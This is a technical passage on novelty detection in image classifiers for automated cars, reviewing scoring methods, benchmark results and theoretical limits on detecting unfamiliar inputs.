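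A detector that reads only the last layers would mistake such a picture of noise for a familiar object. That kind of noise is unlikely to appear on a street, so the experiment gives little idea of how often an automated car would encounter the problem. It does show that very different inputs can have almost the same representation, even in networks that classify ordinary photographs well.

A partial remedy is to use a detector that reads several layers. In the networks that Feather and colleagues studied, information flows in one direction, so a difference lost at one layer cannot reappear at a later one. Metamers matched to a photograph at a late layer generally still differ from it at earlier layers, where the detector may detect them.

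Using several networks may also help. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that late-layer metamers of a single network remain unrecognisable, but that images matched to several networks at once can look natural and recognisable. Each network evidently discards some information that the others keep. Networks trained on similar data can still share a blind spot, for example if no vehicle in any of their training sets moves sideways.

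### Whether foundation models solve the problem

Broad training helps because a model can learn a missing direction if it varies anywhere in the training data. The engineers' own recordings contain no car that moves sideways. A foundation model trained on all kinds of video has also seen crabs, dancers and furniture on wheels, so it may well have a feature for sideways motion that also responds to a car.

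Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a narrow network on microscope images of colon tissue and used a distance score to detect other kinds of image. To catch 95% of handwritten digits, the detector had to raise false alarms on 27% of ordinary tissue images, although nobody would confuse the two. When they applied the same type of score to features from DINOv2, a foundation model, the false alarm rate fell to 0.0% for digits and was 0.1% for chest X-rays. They included the X-rays because they think DINOv2 did not train on such images, so prior exposure alone would not explain its success.

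The result reversed for types of colon tissue that they had left out of training. When set to catch 95% of these, the detector raised false alarms on 40% of ordinary images with the narrow network's features and on 67% with DINOv2's. The same contrast appears across the eight collections in the 2026 paper. With DINOv2, the average AUROC is 0.996 for images from elsewhere and 0.623 for new classes within the same collection. An unfamiliar vehicle on an ordinary street is more like a new class within the collection, so the lower number is more relevant to an automated car.

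Yang and colleagues attribute the weak result to a lack of features that separate the classes. That may be right, but they did not train an oracle on the DINOv2 features, so it is also possible that the features contain the difference and the distance score gives it too little weight, as in the example with $0.01\,x_3$.

Engineers often fine-tune a foundation model, which means they continue training it on their own labelled data. This can bring the original problem back. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on the narrow collections, the average false alarm rate on normal images rose from 1.1% to 22.3%, with the detector set to catch 95% of images from elsewhere. Fine-tuning did improve detection of new classes within the same collection, where the false alarm rate fell from 81% to 68%.

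One workaround is to keep an unchanged copy of the foundation model alongside the fine-tuned network. In the 2025 paper, the unchanged model first rejects any image that lies further from the training data than 99% of the training images do. A second detector, which uses the fine-tuned network, then checks the remaining images. This lowered the average false alarm rate across ten collections from 25.8% to 2.5% for images from elsewhere, but left it almost unchanged at 64% for new classes. The method worked much less well on a collection of rock photographs, where outliers such as a picture of a marble countertop raised the threshold.

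The 2026 paper instead trains the narrow network to predict both its labels and the part of the DINOv2 representation that is unrelated to the classes. This lowered the average false alarm rate from 25.6% to 13.9% for images from elsewhere and from 70% to 59% for new classes. Yang and colleagues still describe detecting new classes within a narrow collection as largely unsolved.

Larger models do better in Li and colleagues' tests too. One method they tested treats an input as novel when the classifier's highest class score is low. At the setting that accepts 95% of normal images, this method let through 80% of ImageNet-OOD with ResNet-50 and 45% with the largest DINOv2. That is a big improvement, but missing nearly half of the novel images is still too many for a safety device. Current models would probably do better, since DINOv2 dates from 2023 and Yang and colleagues used its smallest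 version.

High scores can also mislead, because a foundation model may have trained on the supposedly novel classes. Li and colleagues compared 54 models and found that AUROC jumped for some of the best ones while their accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Those models had trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the photographs in ImageNet-OOD come. The higher AUROC is useful to an engineer who needs to detect classes in that collection, but it is little evidence that the models will detect objects missing from it.

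The data also has to vary in the right way. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It detected bottles and cans as novel, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

The committee notes that researchers currently tackle the problem by making their training data as diverse as they can, but warns that nothing guarantees the data will cover every direction that matters. Engineers also can't check this before a system goes into service. A team that knows about horses on roads can photograph some and train an oracle to see whether the model's features separate them from other road users, but it can't do this for a vehicle that nobody has thought of.

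## How novelty scores work and what they miss

A novelty detector turns an input, or a representation of it made up of perhaps a thousand numbers, into a single novelty score. There are dozens of ways to do this, and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 of them. Most scores measure how far the input lies from the training data, how confident the classifier is, how well a model can reconstruct the input, how probable the input is, or how much several models disagree. All of these tend to change when an input is novel, but they also change for other reasons, and some novel inputs don't change them at all.

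### Distance to the training data

The simplest score is the distance to the nearest training example:

$$A(x) = \min_i d(z, z_i)$$

Here $z$ is the representation of the new input, $z_i$ that of training example $i$, and $d$ a measure of distance. Averaging the distance over the $k$ nearest examples makes the score less sensitive to a single unusual example. Another version, the local outlier factor, divides the distance by the neighbours' distances to their own neighbours, since some classes are more spread out than others.

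The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual examples with a summary of each class. Engineers compute the average representation $\mu_k$ of every class $k$, and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$A(x) = \min_k\, (z - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

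If the features vary independently, this formula divides each feature's deviation by its standard deviation, squares the result and adds everything up.

The sum becomes less sensitive to a deviation in a single feature as the number of features grows. Suppose an input is ordinary except in one feature, where it lies five standard deviations from the average. This adds 25 to the squared distance. With 10 independent, normally distributed features, the squared distance of ordinary inputs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 10} \approx 4.5$, so the extra 25 is about 5.6 standard deviations. A threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary inputs catches more than nine in ten such inputs.

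With 10,000 features, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 141$, so the extra 25 is about 0.18 standard deviations. The detector now flags about 7% of the novel inputs, hardly more than the 5% of ordinary inputs it flags by mistake. Correlated features don't change the arithmetic, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ converts them into uncorrelated directions with equal spread. Keeping only the directions that matter would help, but engineers can't choose them in advance, for the reasons given in the previous section.

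Distance scores did badly in early tests on deep networks. Dietterich reports a test on CIFAR-100, with 80 known and 20 novel classes, in which the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.44, worse than guessing. Using the classifier's highest class score instead gave an AUROC of 0.72.

### Classifier confidence

The highest class score, usually called the maximum logit, costs nothing extra because the classifier has already computed it. The highest class probability, or maximum softmax probability, is just as cheap. A low value of either is the sign of novelty:

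$$A_{\text{logit}}(x) = -\max_k \ell_k \qquad\qquad A_{\text{prob}}(x) = -\max_k p(k \mid x)$$

The probability score and the maximum logit can disagree because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores. In the toy classifier from the first section, the rider on the one-wheeled board scored 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car, which gave a pedestrian probability of 93.6%. An ordinary pedestrian who scored 8, 5 and 4 would get the same probability, so the probability score can't separate the two, while the maximum logit is 4 for the rider and 8 for the pedestrian.

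Li and colleagues object to both scores on principle, because an input can be easy to label without being familiar. They trained a small network to tell cars from lorries and then showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as lorries, about as confidently as it labelled real lorries.

They then tested 14 larger networks, trained on or adapted to ImageNet, on three collections of novel images. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the highest-probability score missed 66.5% of the novel images on average. The maximum logit and two related scores also missed more than 60%. One class of novel images, striped textures, was nearly indistinguishable from normal photographs.

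The network can also have low confidence on normal images. Many ImageNet images contain objects from several classes, such as a keyboard and a screen on a desk, and the network divides its confidence between them. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these ambiguous but normal images from novel ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. A car that relied on confidence would have similar trouble telling a strange vehicle from a distant figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist.

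### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that a novel object gets a low maximum logit, and so can be detected, mainly because it lacks the features the network has learned to detect. Any new features it has contribute only a little. In one of their networks, trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, an image from a known class produced about ten features with a value above 1, while an image from one of the other four classes produced about six.

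To find out which features were responsible, Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on eight classes of object, including aeroplanes, dogs and trains. They took images in which the objects were already outlined, blurred everything inside the outlines and left the background sharp. If blurring lowered a feature's value, the feature must have been responding to something on the object. They call this a presence feature, and a positive one if it raises the classifier's score for the class.

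They then gave the network 857 images from seven other classes, such as cats and buses, and calculated how much each group of features lowered the highest class score. The lowest-scoring image scored about 7.5 below an average known image. Positive presence features accounted for 6.2 of that shortfall, and features that count against the class and normally stay low when the object is there accounted for another 1.1. Positive presence features also accounted for nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 images.

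This is good evidence for the hypothesis in that network, although the detector was weak, with an AUROC of 0.671. Blurring also leaves the object's outline intact, so the method can miss features that respond only to shape.

The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake, one of which is a false alarm when something hides part of a familiar object. Dietterich and Guyer tested this by using the blurred images as the normal ones, and the AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked van could cause the same kind of false alarm.

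The other mistake is to miss a novelty that is added to familiar features. Dietterich's example is an elephant with wings. The head, trunk and legs produce a high elephant score, and the wings don't affect it. The rider on the one-wheeled board is similar, since the upright person has every feature of a pedestrian and the board only adds a new one. A picture of a novel object next to a familiar one can also get a high score for the familiar object, so Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the separate objects first and scoring each on its own.

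A new class that closely resembles a known one shares nearly all of its features, so a model can confidently mistake it for the known class. Lang (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition*, calls these errors the "familiarity trap".

Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis distance, because the maximum logit considers only the features relevant to each class. It did in their tests, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. Rozumnyi and colleagues later found a different ranking on their own collection. Six of the eight networks they tested, a mix of newer and older ones, had the lowest miss rate with a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every representation to the same length. The scaling removes overall size, one of the signals the familiarity hypothesis relies on, so missing features can't be the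 whole explanation in those networks.

### Using features that the classifier ignores

A network that has to recognise both elephants and birds may well have a feature for wings. Its elephant classifier ignores wings because it gives that feature a weight near zero, but the feature's value is still in the representation. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score that uses this value.

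Their method first finds the class $m$ with the highest score. It then makes a list that contains every feature twice, once as it is and once multiplied by its weight for that class:

$$C = (z_1, \ldots, z_d,\; w_{1m} z_1, \ldots, w_{dm} z_d)$$

The method compares the direction of this list with $\bar{C}_m$, the average list for correctly classified training images of class $m$, and multiplies the result by the highest class score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and written $\lambda$:

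$$S(x) = \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(C, \bar{C}_m)\right)$$

A low $S$ is a sign of novelty. Suppose a network has features for an elephant's head, its trunk and wings, with elephant weights of 2, 1.5 and 0. An ordinary elephant has the features (3, 2, 0), and the winged one has (3, 2, 4). Both get an elephant score of 2 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 = 9, so the maximum logit is the same. Their lists are (3, 2, 0, 6, 3, 0) and (3, 2, 4, 6, 3, 0), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.885. If the average elephant is like the ordinary one, the factor that multiplies $\lambda$ falls from 1 to 0.94. Whether this drop triggers an alarm depends on how much ordinary elephants vary.

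In one ImageNet class that Rabinowitz and colleagues examined, the maximum logit averaged 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for novel images that the network assigned to that class. The COSTARR averages were proportionally further apart, at 0.647 and 0.369.

The overall gains are smaller than this example suggests. Rabinowitz and colleagues measured accuracy on a mixture of known and novel images, using a threshold they had fixed beforehand on other data. The novel images came from NINCO, a collection whose makers checked every picture for known classes. Accuracy rose from 75.8% for the best earlier method to 78.8% with the Hiera-H network, and from 75.5% to 75.6% with ConvNeXtV2-H.

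They also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. With Hiera-H, either half of the list alone did almost as well as the whole. With the older ResNet-50, the weighted half alone did very badly, while the unweighted half came close to the full method. So the unweighted features seem more dependable, as one would expect if the weights hide the wings. COSTARR can't help when the network has no wing feature.

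Other combinations have had mixed results. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to the highest class probability. This improved performance on textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on photographs of plants and animals or on ImageNet-OOD.

### Reconstruction and density

Reconstruction methods, introduced in the previous section, measure the difference between the input $x$ and its rebuilt copy $\hat{x}$:

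$$A(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert$$

Dietterich traces the idea to NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its network predicted a steering angle from the camera image and also reconstructed the image. If the reconstruction was poor, the steering angle was probably unreliable.

Choosing how much the network can store is difficult. If it can store very little, it copies even normal images poorly, but if it can store a lot, it learns to compress images in general and rebuilds novel ones as well as normal ones. Dietterich says very few people can get the method to work, which fits the poor results on colour photographs and textures in the previous section.

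A density model instead learns a function $p(x)$ that is high where training examples are common, and the score is $A(x) = -\log p(x)$. This score can fail badly, even though it seems to be the most direct way to define novelty. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 0.091 for a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers. This means that in about 91% of random pairs of one house number and one CIFAR-10 photograph, the model gave the house number the higher density.

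One reason is that density models of images tend to capture how neighbouring pixels relate more than what the picture shows. Another is that the densest point need not be typical. If 10,000 independent, normally distributed measurements each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point where all of them are 0 has the highest density. But samples nearly always lie about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ away from that point, so an input there would be extremely unusual.

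Researchers have therefore tried to measure how typical an input is. Li and colleagues point out that how typical it looks depends on the property one checks. The all-zero point, for example, is very unusual in its distance from the centre but ordinary in the average of its measurements. In Barkley and colleagues' comparison, a typicality test raises the AUROC on house numbers to 0.870. On CIFAR-100, whose classes are more like those of CIFAR-10, the AUROC is only 0.548.

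Li and colleagues have a more basic objection. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ is novel depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x)}$$

and a model of normal data supplies only the denominator. Imagine a collection that is half dogs, from 1,000 breeds, and half cats, from 10 breeds. Each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so an accurate density model can treat every dog as far more novel than any cat. This is no use to someone who wants to detect other animals.

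They also found that a density model that fits more closely can be a worse detector. They fitted one to the features of an ImageNet network, then made the fit worse in small steps. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved with every step.

### Disagreement between models

Confidence alone can't separate an ambiguous input from a novel one, but an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, may be able to. Suppose two networks each give a distant figure a 50% chance of being a pedestrian and 50% of being a cyclist. Their predictions match, and both indicate that the figure is ambiguous. Now suppose that for the rider on the board, one network gives 100% to pedestrian and the other gives 100% to cyclist. The average is again 50% each, but the two predictions are different.

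The usual measure subtracts the average uncertainty of the members from the uncertainty of their average prediction:

$$A(x) = H\!\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\right) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the prediction of network $i$, $M$ is the number of networks and $H$ is entropy, which is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The distant figure scores 1 − 1 = 0 and the rider scores 1 − 0 = 1. If both networks were certain that the rider was a pedestrian, the score would be 0 and the detector would miss the novelty.

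A Bayesian model has the same purpose, but it uses a range of parameter values that fit the training data instead of a few separate networks. Li and colleagues argue that the signal weakens as normal data accumulate, because fewer parameter values fit. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and lorries from fixed features. Detection got worse with more training data, until it was close to a single ordinary model's performance.

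Li and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles of whole networks but do not run the same test on them. The argument is less convincing for ensembles, because two networks can agree on every normal image and still differ on a strange one. No amount of normal data determines how they respond to it. How often they differ depends on whether they have learned different features. Relatedly, Dietterich and Guyer say that ensembles need to explore different representations to improve detection substantially.

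### Training on outliers

All of these scores try to detect novelty without having seen any. Outlier exposure drops this restriction. Engineers collect images that belong to none of the known classes and train the classifier to be uncertain about them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\,\text{normal}}\,\big[\text{loss}(x, y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\,\text{outlier}}\,\big[\text{loss}(x', u)\big]$$

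The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second is smallest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, written $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the second term's weight. *AOE* (2026) still uses this method, with 200 ImageNet classes as known and the other 800 as outliers.

Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, using small photographs from 597 other classes as outliers. The network became better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers. Its accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures of the known classes also fell by more than 10%. A similar drop in a car's vision system could make it worse at recognizing ordinary pedestrians in the rain.

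Adding an "unseen" class to the classifier also works mainly for objects like the training examples, as in the test with cups and skyscrapers in the previous section. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) finds the same problem in detectors tuned on examples of novelty. Tuning improved results on new images from the collection used for tuning, but brought no such gain when the researchers held out the entire collection.

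Dietterich and Guyer used additional images differently. They trained a network on 10 known classes from CIFAR-100 and 80 others, each with its own label, then computed the maximum logit over only the 10 known classes. The AUROC on 10 further classes rose from 0.757 to 0.886. As with foundation models, more varied training taught the network more features.

### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

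Rozumnyi and colleagues summarize how well current detectors do when ImageNet is the normal data. The figures below show the miss rate at 95% acceptance for EVA02-L, the most accurate network in their study.

| Novel images | Missed |
|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% |
| Species (animals and plants) | 40.2% |
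| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These are much better than the averages above 60% that Li and colleagues reported a year earlier, but they overstate the detectors' performance. For each row, Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the best of the 21 scores after seeing the results, which nobody can do for an unknown novelty. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the photographs in ImageNet-OOD. The 40.2% figure, however, may understate performance, since the full Species collection can contain some images of known classes.

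The last row is the collection that Rozumnyi and colleagues built. They started from mislabelled ImageNet pictures, such as a fish called a Denison barb labelled as an electric ray, and kept 655 that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. These pictures had already misled people, so they are harder than most inputs a detector will receive, but they are good examples of novel objects that closely resemble known ones.

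Another experiment on the same images used models that compare pictures with words. If $a(x, t)$ measures how well picture $x$ matches name $t$, the score is the share of the total match that goes to known names:

$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x, t)}{\sum_{\text{known}} a(x, t) + \sum_{\text{other}} a(x, t)}$$

A low share suggests novelty. The result depends heavily on the list of other names. With 5,000 words from a general dictionary, the model SigLIP2-g missed 69% of the novel images. With about 19,600 names that a language model suggested as close relatives of the known classes, it missed 51%. With the correct names of the novel objects, it missed 6%.

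The model's features were therefore good enough for almost all the images, but the model lacked the right names. A language model can suggest names of existing things that the engineers forgot, which helps with known gaps, but it can't name a vehicle that nobody has invented yet.

An engineer can't simply pick the score that wins a benchmark. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) finds that replacing either the normal data or the underlying model changes which score works best, and that most of these changes are too clear to be chance. Average results can also hide large differences between classes, according to *GHOST*, so a detector might do well around lorries and poorly around pedestrians.

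Sometimes a detector scores badly because the test is flawed. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a class of documents that was supposed to be novel. That class was in the data used to fit the detector. When the researchers removed it from the fitting data, the AUROC on the same class was 0.911.

### False alarms when novelty is rare

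Novel images are rare on the road, but benchmarks usually contain thousands of them. Suppose a car's camera records a million frames, 100 of which show something novel. A detector whose threshold accepts 95% of normal frames raises false alarms on 5% of the 999,900 normal frames, or about 50,000. If it misses 60% of the novel frames, it catches 40, so only about one alarm in 1,250 is genuine. At ten frames per second, a million frames take about 28 hours to record, so the detector raises an alarm every two seconds on average.

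Lowering the miss rate hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 100 novel frames at the same threshold, only one alarm in 500 would be genuine. With 40 frames caught, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.004% for half of the alarms to be genuine. Engineers can achieve that by moving the threshold, but the detector then misses more novel frames, and the miss rate at 95% acceptance doesn't show how many more.

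They can also require the alarm to persist over several frames. If errors in successive frames were independent, only about one in 8,000 runs of three normal frames would give three false alarms. But successive frames show nearly the same scene, so a reflection that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next.

### Inputs far from the training data

Novelty detectors work best on inputs that are very different from anything in the training data. Barkley and colleagues took features from DINOv3-L, a foundation model, without fine-tuning it, and computed a Mahalanobis distance from a single average, without class labels. When the novel images were of a different kind from the normal data, such as faces or house numbers with CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the AUROC was at least 0.983. On harder tests with 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, it was 0.908 for NINCO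 and 0.865 for SSB-hard.

The choice of score mattered less as the model grew. On the two harder tests, the simple distance and a more elaborate method differed by 0.093 on average with the smallest DINOv3 model and by 0.005 with the largest. If this pattern holds more widely, engineers would gain more from better features than from a more elaborate score.

*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports a similar contrast between far and near inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its detector misses none of the handwritten digits but 37% of the images from CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the normal data, it misses 18% of the texture images and 61% of the images from NINCO.

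A poor score can still lose this advantage. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports that one score, the highest class probability from a network called ConvNeXt-B, misses 72% of images from three collections that researchers class as far from ImageNet. The best combination in the same comparison misses 37%.

An automated car can meet inputs of this kind, for example when mud covers the lens or a knock leaves the camera pointing at the sky. A detector with good features would probably catch these, and their scores may be far enough from those of normal inputs to allow a strict threshold with few false alarms. New types of road user are harder to detect. Dietterich (2021) observed that it is easier for researchers to test detectors on a separate collection of images, but that new categories matter much more in practice.

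## What has been proved about detecting the unknown

Benchmarks cover only novelties somebody has collected, so they can't show whether a detector would catch others. Several researchers have therefore tried to prove what guarantees are possible for a detector trained only on normal data.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose engineers record the lengths of 10,000 ordinary vehicles, and every car is shorter than 6 metres and every lorry is longer than 7. Then a 6.5-metre vehicle appears. In one case, short lorries like this are ordinary traffic, and the recordings happen to include none. In the other, ordinary lorries are never that short, and the vehicle is a new kind that can slide sideways. The recordings are the same in both cases, so a detector trained on them gives the vehicle the same score. If it raises an alarm, it is wrong in the first case, and if it doesn't, it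 is wrong in the second.

The first world is plausible. If short lorries make up a share $p$ of ordinary traffic, the chance that $n$ independent recordings contain none is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1 in 10,000 and $n$ is 10,000, this is about 37%. If ordinary traffic includes 100 kinds of vehicle this rare, the recordings will miss about 37 of them. Ten times as many recordings would include nearly all of these kinds but still miss many that are ten times rarer.

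Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove a general limit on novelty detection. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are novel, and suppose that no input can be both normal and novel. Then no learning method can keep its expected error rate below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every possible distribution of normal and novel inputs. If 1% of inputs are novel, the limit is 0.99%. Accepting every input as normal gives an error rate of 1%, so no method can guarantee a noticeably lower error rate than having no detector.

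Every way out adds an assumption about the world:

- If normal lengths have no gaps, 6.5 metres is normal, because both shorter and longer vehicles are.
- If ordinary vehicles are never very rare at any length where they occur at all, 10,000 recordings without a 6.5-metre vehicle are strong evidence that it is novel.
- If novel vehicles always differ from ordinary ones by some minimum, it is safe to accept any length close to a recorded one.
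- Outlier exposure works if future novelties resemble the outliers used in training.
- A foundation model helps if its training data vary in the direction that matters.

Any of these can be false on a real street.

### Different inputs with the same score

A novelty detector can fail even if it knows the exact distribution of normal inputs, meaning how often each one occurs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for practically any novelty score, there is some other distribution on which such a detector does no better than chance.

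The proof uses the fact that a score reduces a complicated input to one number, so many inputs share a score. Shifting probability among those inputs changes what arrives but not the scores. If $P$ is the normal distribution, $Q$ the shifted one and $A$ the novelty score, then for every threshold $t$

$$\Pr_Q\big(A(x) > t\big) = \Pr_P\big(A(x) > t\big)$$

The left side is the share of novel inputs the detector catches, and the right side is its false alarm rate. When the two are equal at every threshold, the AUROC is 0.5.

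For example, suppose silver, black, white and blue cars each make up a quarter of traffic. A density score gives all four colours the same value, so it can't distinguish a street with only blue cars from a normal one. That street poses little danger, and each blue car is normal. But when a trained network computes the score, inputs that never occur in normal data can get the same score as normal ones, as with the sideways car whose representation matched an ordinary car's.

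Zhang and colleagues also prove that every detector makes some errors if the same input can be either normal or novel. The asphalt coating that differs from ordinary asphalt only in ultraviolet light is an example, since the camera's readings are the same for both.

### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A density is an amount of probability per unit of measurement, so it depends on the unit. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how much this matters. If $z = f(x)$ is another way to record the same measurement, and $f$ is invertible, the densities are related by

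$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose one team records a vehicle's speed $x$ as a fraction of 100 km/h, and ordinary speeds have the density $p_X(x) = 1.5\sqrt{x}$ between 0 and 1. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so another team records $z = x^2$, the braking distance as a fraction of its value at 100 km/h. The formula gives

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{1.5\sqrt{x}}{2x} = \frac{0.75}{\sqrt{x}}$$

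At 25 km/h the density is 0.75 for the first team and 1.5 for the second. At 100 km/h these values are swapped. If both teams set their detectors to accept the densest 95% of traffic, the first detector flags vehicles slower than about 14 km/h and the second flags vehicles faster than about 97 km/h. The detectors differ even though both teams have a perfect density model and anyone can compute one measurement from the other.

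Le Lan and Dinh prove that changing coordinates can alter the ranking in almost any way. If a density is positive everywhere, some invertible change of coordinates gives each point any chosen density, provided the chosen values vary continuously and stay above some positive minimum. Tests of how typical an input is have the same weakness, because in some coordinates the density is uniform and every point is equally typical.

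They also construct an image of 15,625 pixels to show the problem in ordinary pixel values. Nearly all the pixels are very dark, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a slightly lighter dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as unusual, but a density detector flags only the dark grey ones. The very dark pixels are spread over a range of colours about 1,000 times as large as the white pixels' range, so the two groups have equal density.

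One remedy is to divide the density by a second density $b(x)$ that describes where novelties are likely to occur. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But someone has to choose $b$, and using an ordinary density score amounts to choosing a uniform one. The first team has therefore in effect assumed that novelties are spread evenly over speeds, and the second team that they are spread evenly over braking distances.

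The two groups disagree about why density models fail on real images, such as the house numbers in the previous section. Zhang and colleagues assume that no house number could belong to a collection of animals and vehicles. A perfect model would then give every house number a density of zero in any coordinates, so they blame errors in the fitted models. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise makes every image possible, so the two collections overlap. Any overlap removes the guarantee, but the overlap from slight noise is so small that the best possible detector would hardly get worse. Fitting errors are unlikely to be the whole explanation either, since Li and colleagues found a case in which a closer fit made detection worse.

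### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when a detector trained only on normal data gets reliably better with more of it. If a detector $h$ has error rate $R_{\text{in}}$ on normal inputs and $R_{\text{out}}$ on novel ones, its overall error rate is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

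Detection is learnable if some training method produces, from $n$ normal examples, a detector $h_n$ with

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_\alpha(h_n)\big] - \inf_h R_\alpha(h) \le \varepsilon(n), \qquad \varepsilon(n) \to 0$$

The second term is the lowest error rate that the available detectors can approach. The same $\varepsilon(n)$ must work for every share $\alpha$ and every pair of normal and novel distributions under consideration.

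If any of those pairs overlap, detection is not learnable except in trivial cases. Suppose vehicles between 6 and 7 metres long make up 10% of ordinary traffic and 50% of novel traffic. If 1% of all traffic is novel, accepting these vehicles causes errors on 0.5% of all traffic, and rejecting them causes errors on 9.9%. If half of all traffic is novel, the error rates are 25% for accepting them and 5% for rejecting them. The right choice depends on the novel share $\alpha$, and normal data contain no information about it.

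Fang and colleagues then exclude overlap and still find that detection is not learnable if three conditions hold. For every input, at least one available detector must flag it. There must be no limit on how many different inputs a detector can accept. And the detectors must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that they can divide into two groups in every possible way. Common neural networks meet these conditions when there are infinitely many possible inputs. In ordinary classification, by contrast, a finite VC dimension makes learning possible. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC.

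When known and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is learnable for large enough fully connected networks if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, but there are $256^{3{,}000{,}000}$ possible one-megapixel colour images, a number with about 7.2 million digits, so a guarantee that depends on covering them one by one is of no practical use.

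A more useful positive result assumes that a perfect detector exists and that, within a known range, every region where inputs can occur holds a noticeable share of either normal or novel inputs. A region that is still empty after many normal examples must then be novel. The extra error can shrink almost as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In the example of vehicle lengths, these assumptions exclude the world in which short lorries are ordinary but very rare.

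### Novelties at a minimum distance

Garov and Chaudhuri get further by relaxing what counts as learnable. They also allow a method that eventually stops with a good detector, even if nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need. Their results all assume that normal and novel inputs do not overlap:

| Further assumption | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
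| None | No | No |
| Novel inputs are more than a known distance $\tau$ from all normal ones | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs fit in a range of known size |
| The normal or the novel density changes smoothly, at a limited rate | Yes | Yes, if the normal inputs fit in a range of known size |
| Normal inputs form a convex region (no gaps or dents) in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| The same convex region, and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No |

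With a minimum distance, the method accepts an input if it lies within $\tau$ of a training example. This is the nearest-neighbour score from the previous section with $\tau$ as its threshold. It never misses a novelty, because every novelty is more than $\tau$ from every training example. Its only errors are false alarms where it has no examples yet, and these become rarer as data accumulate.

We can estimate how many examples the detector needs by dividing the range of normal inputs into $m$ cells no wider than $\tau$. One example in a cell is enough for the detector to accept the whole cell. After $n$ examples, the empty cells contain on average at most a fraction $m/(en)$ of normal inputs, where $e \approx 2.718$. If vehicles are between 3 and 18 metres long and $\tau$ is half a metre, there are 30 cells, and about 1,100 vehicles are enough to bring the expected false alarm rate down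 to 1%. With three measurements, each divided into 30 steps, the bound rises to about a million vehicles, and with ten measurements to about $2 \times 10^{16}$. Real traffic fills only a small fraction of those cells, so the actual number would be much lower.

Knowing $\tau$ is the harder problem. If the representation discards what distinguishes a novel vehicle from an ordinary one, the two can be at distance zero, and then no positive $\tau$ is valid.

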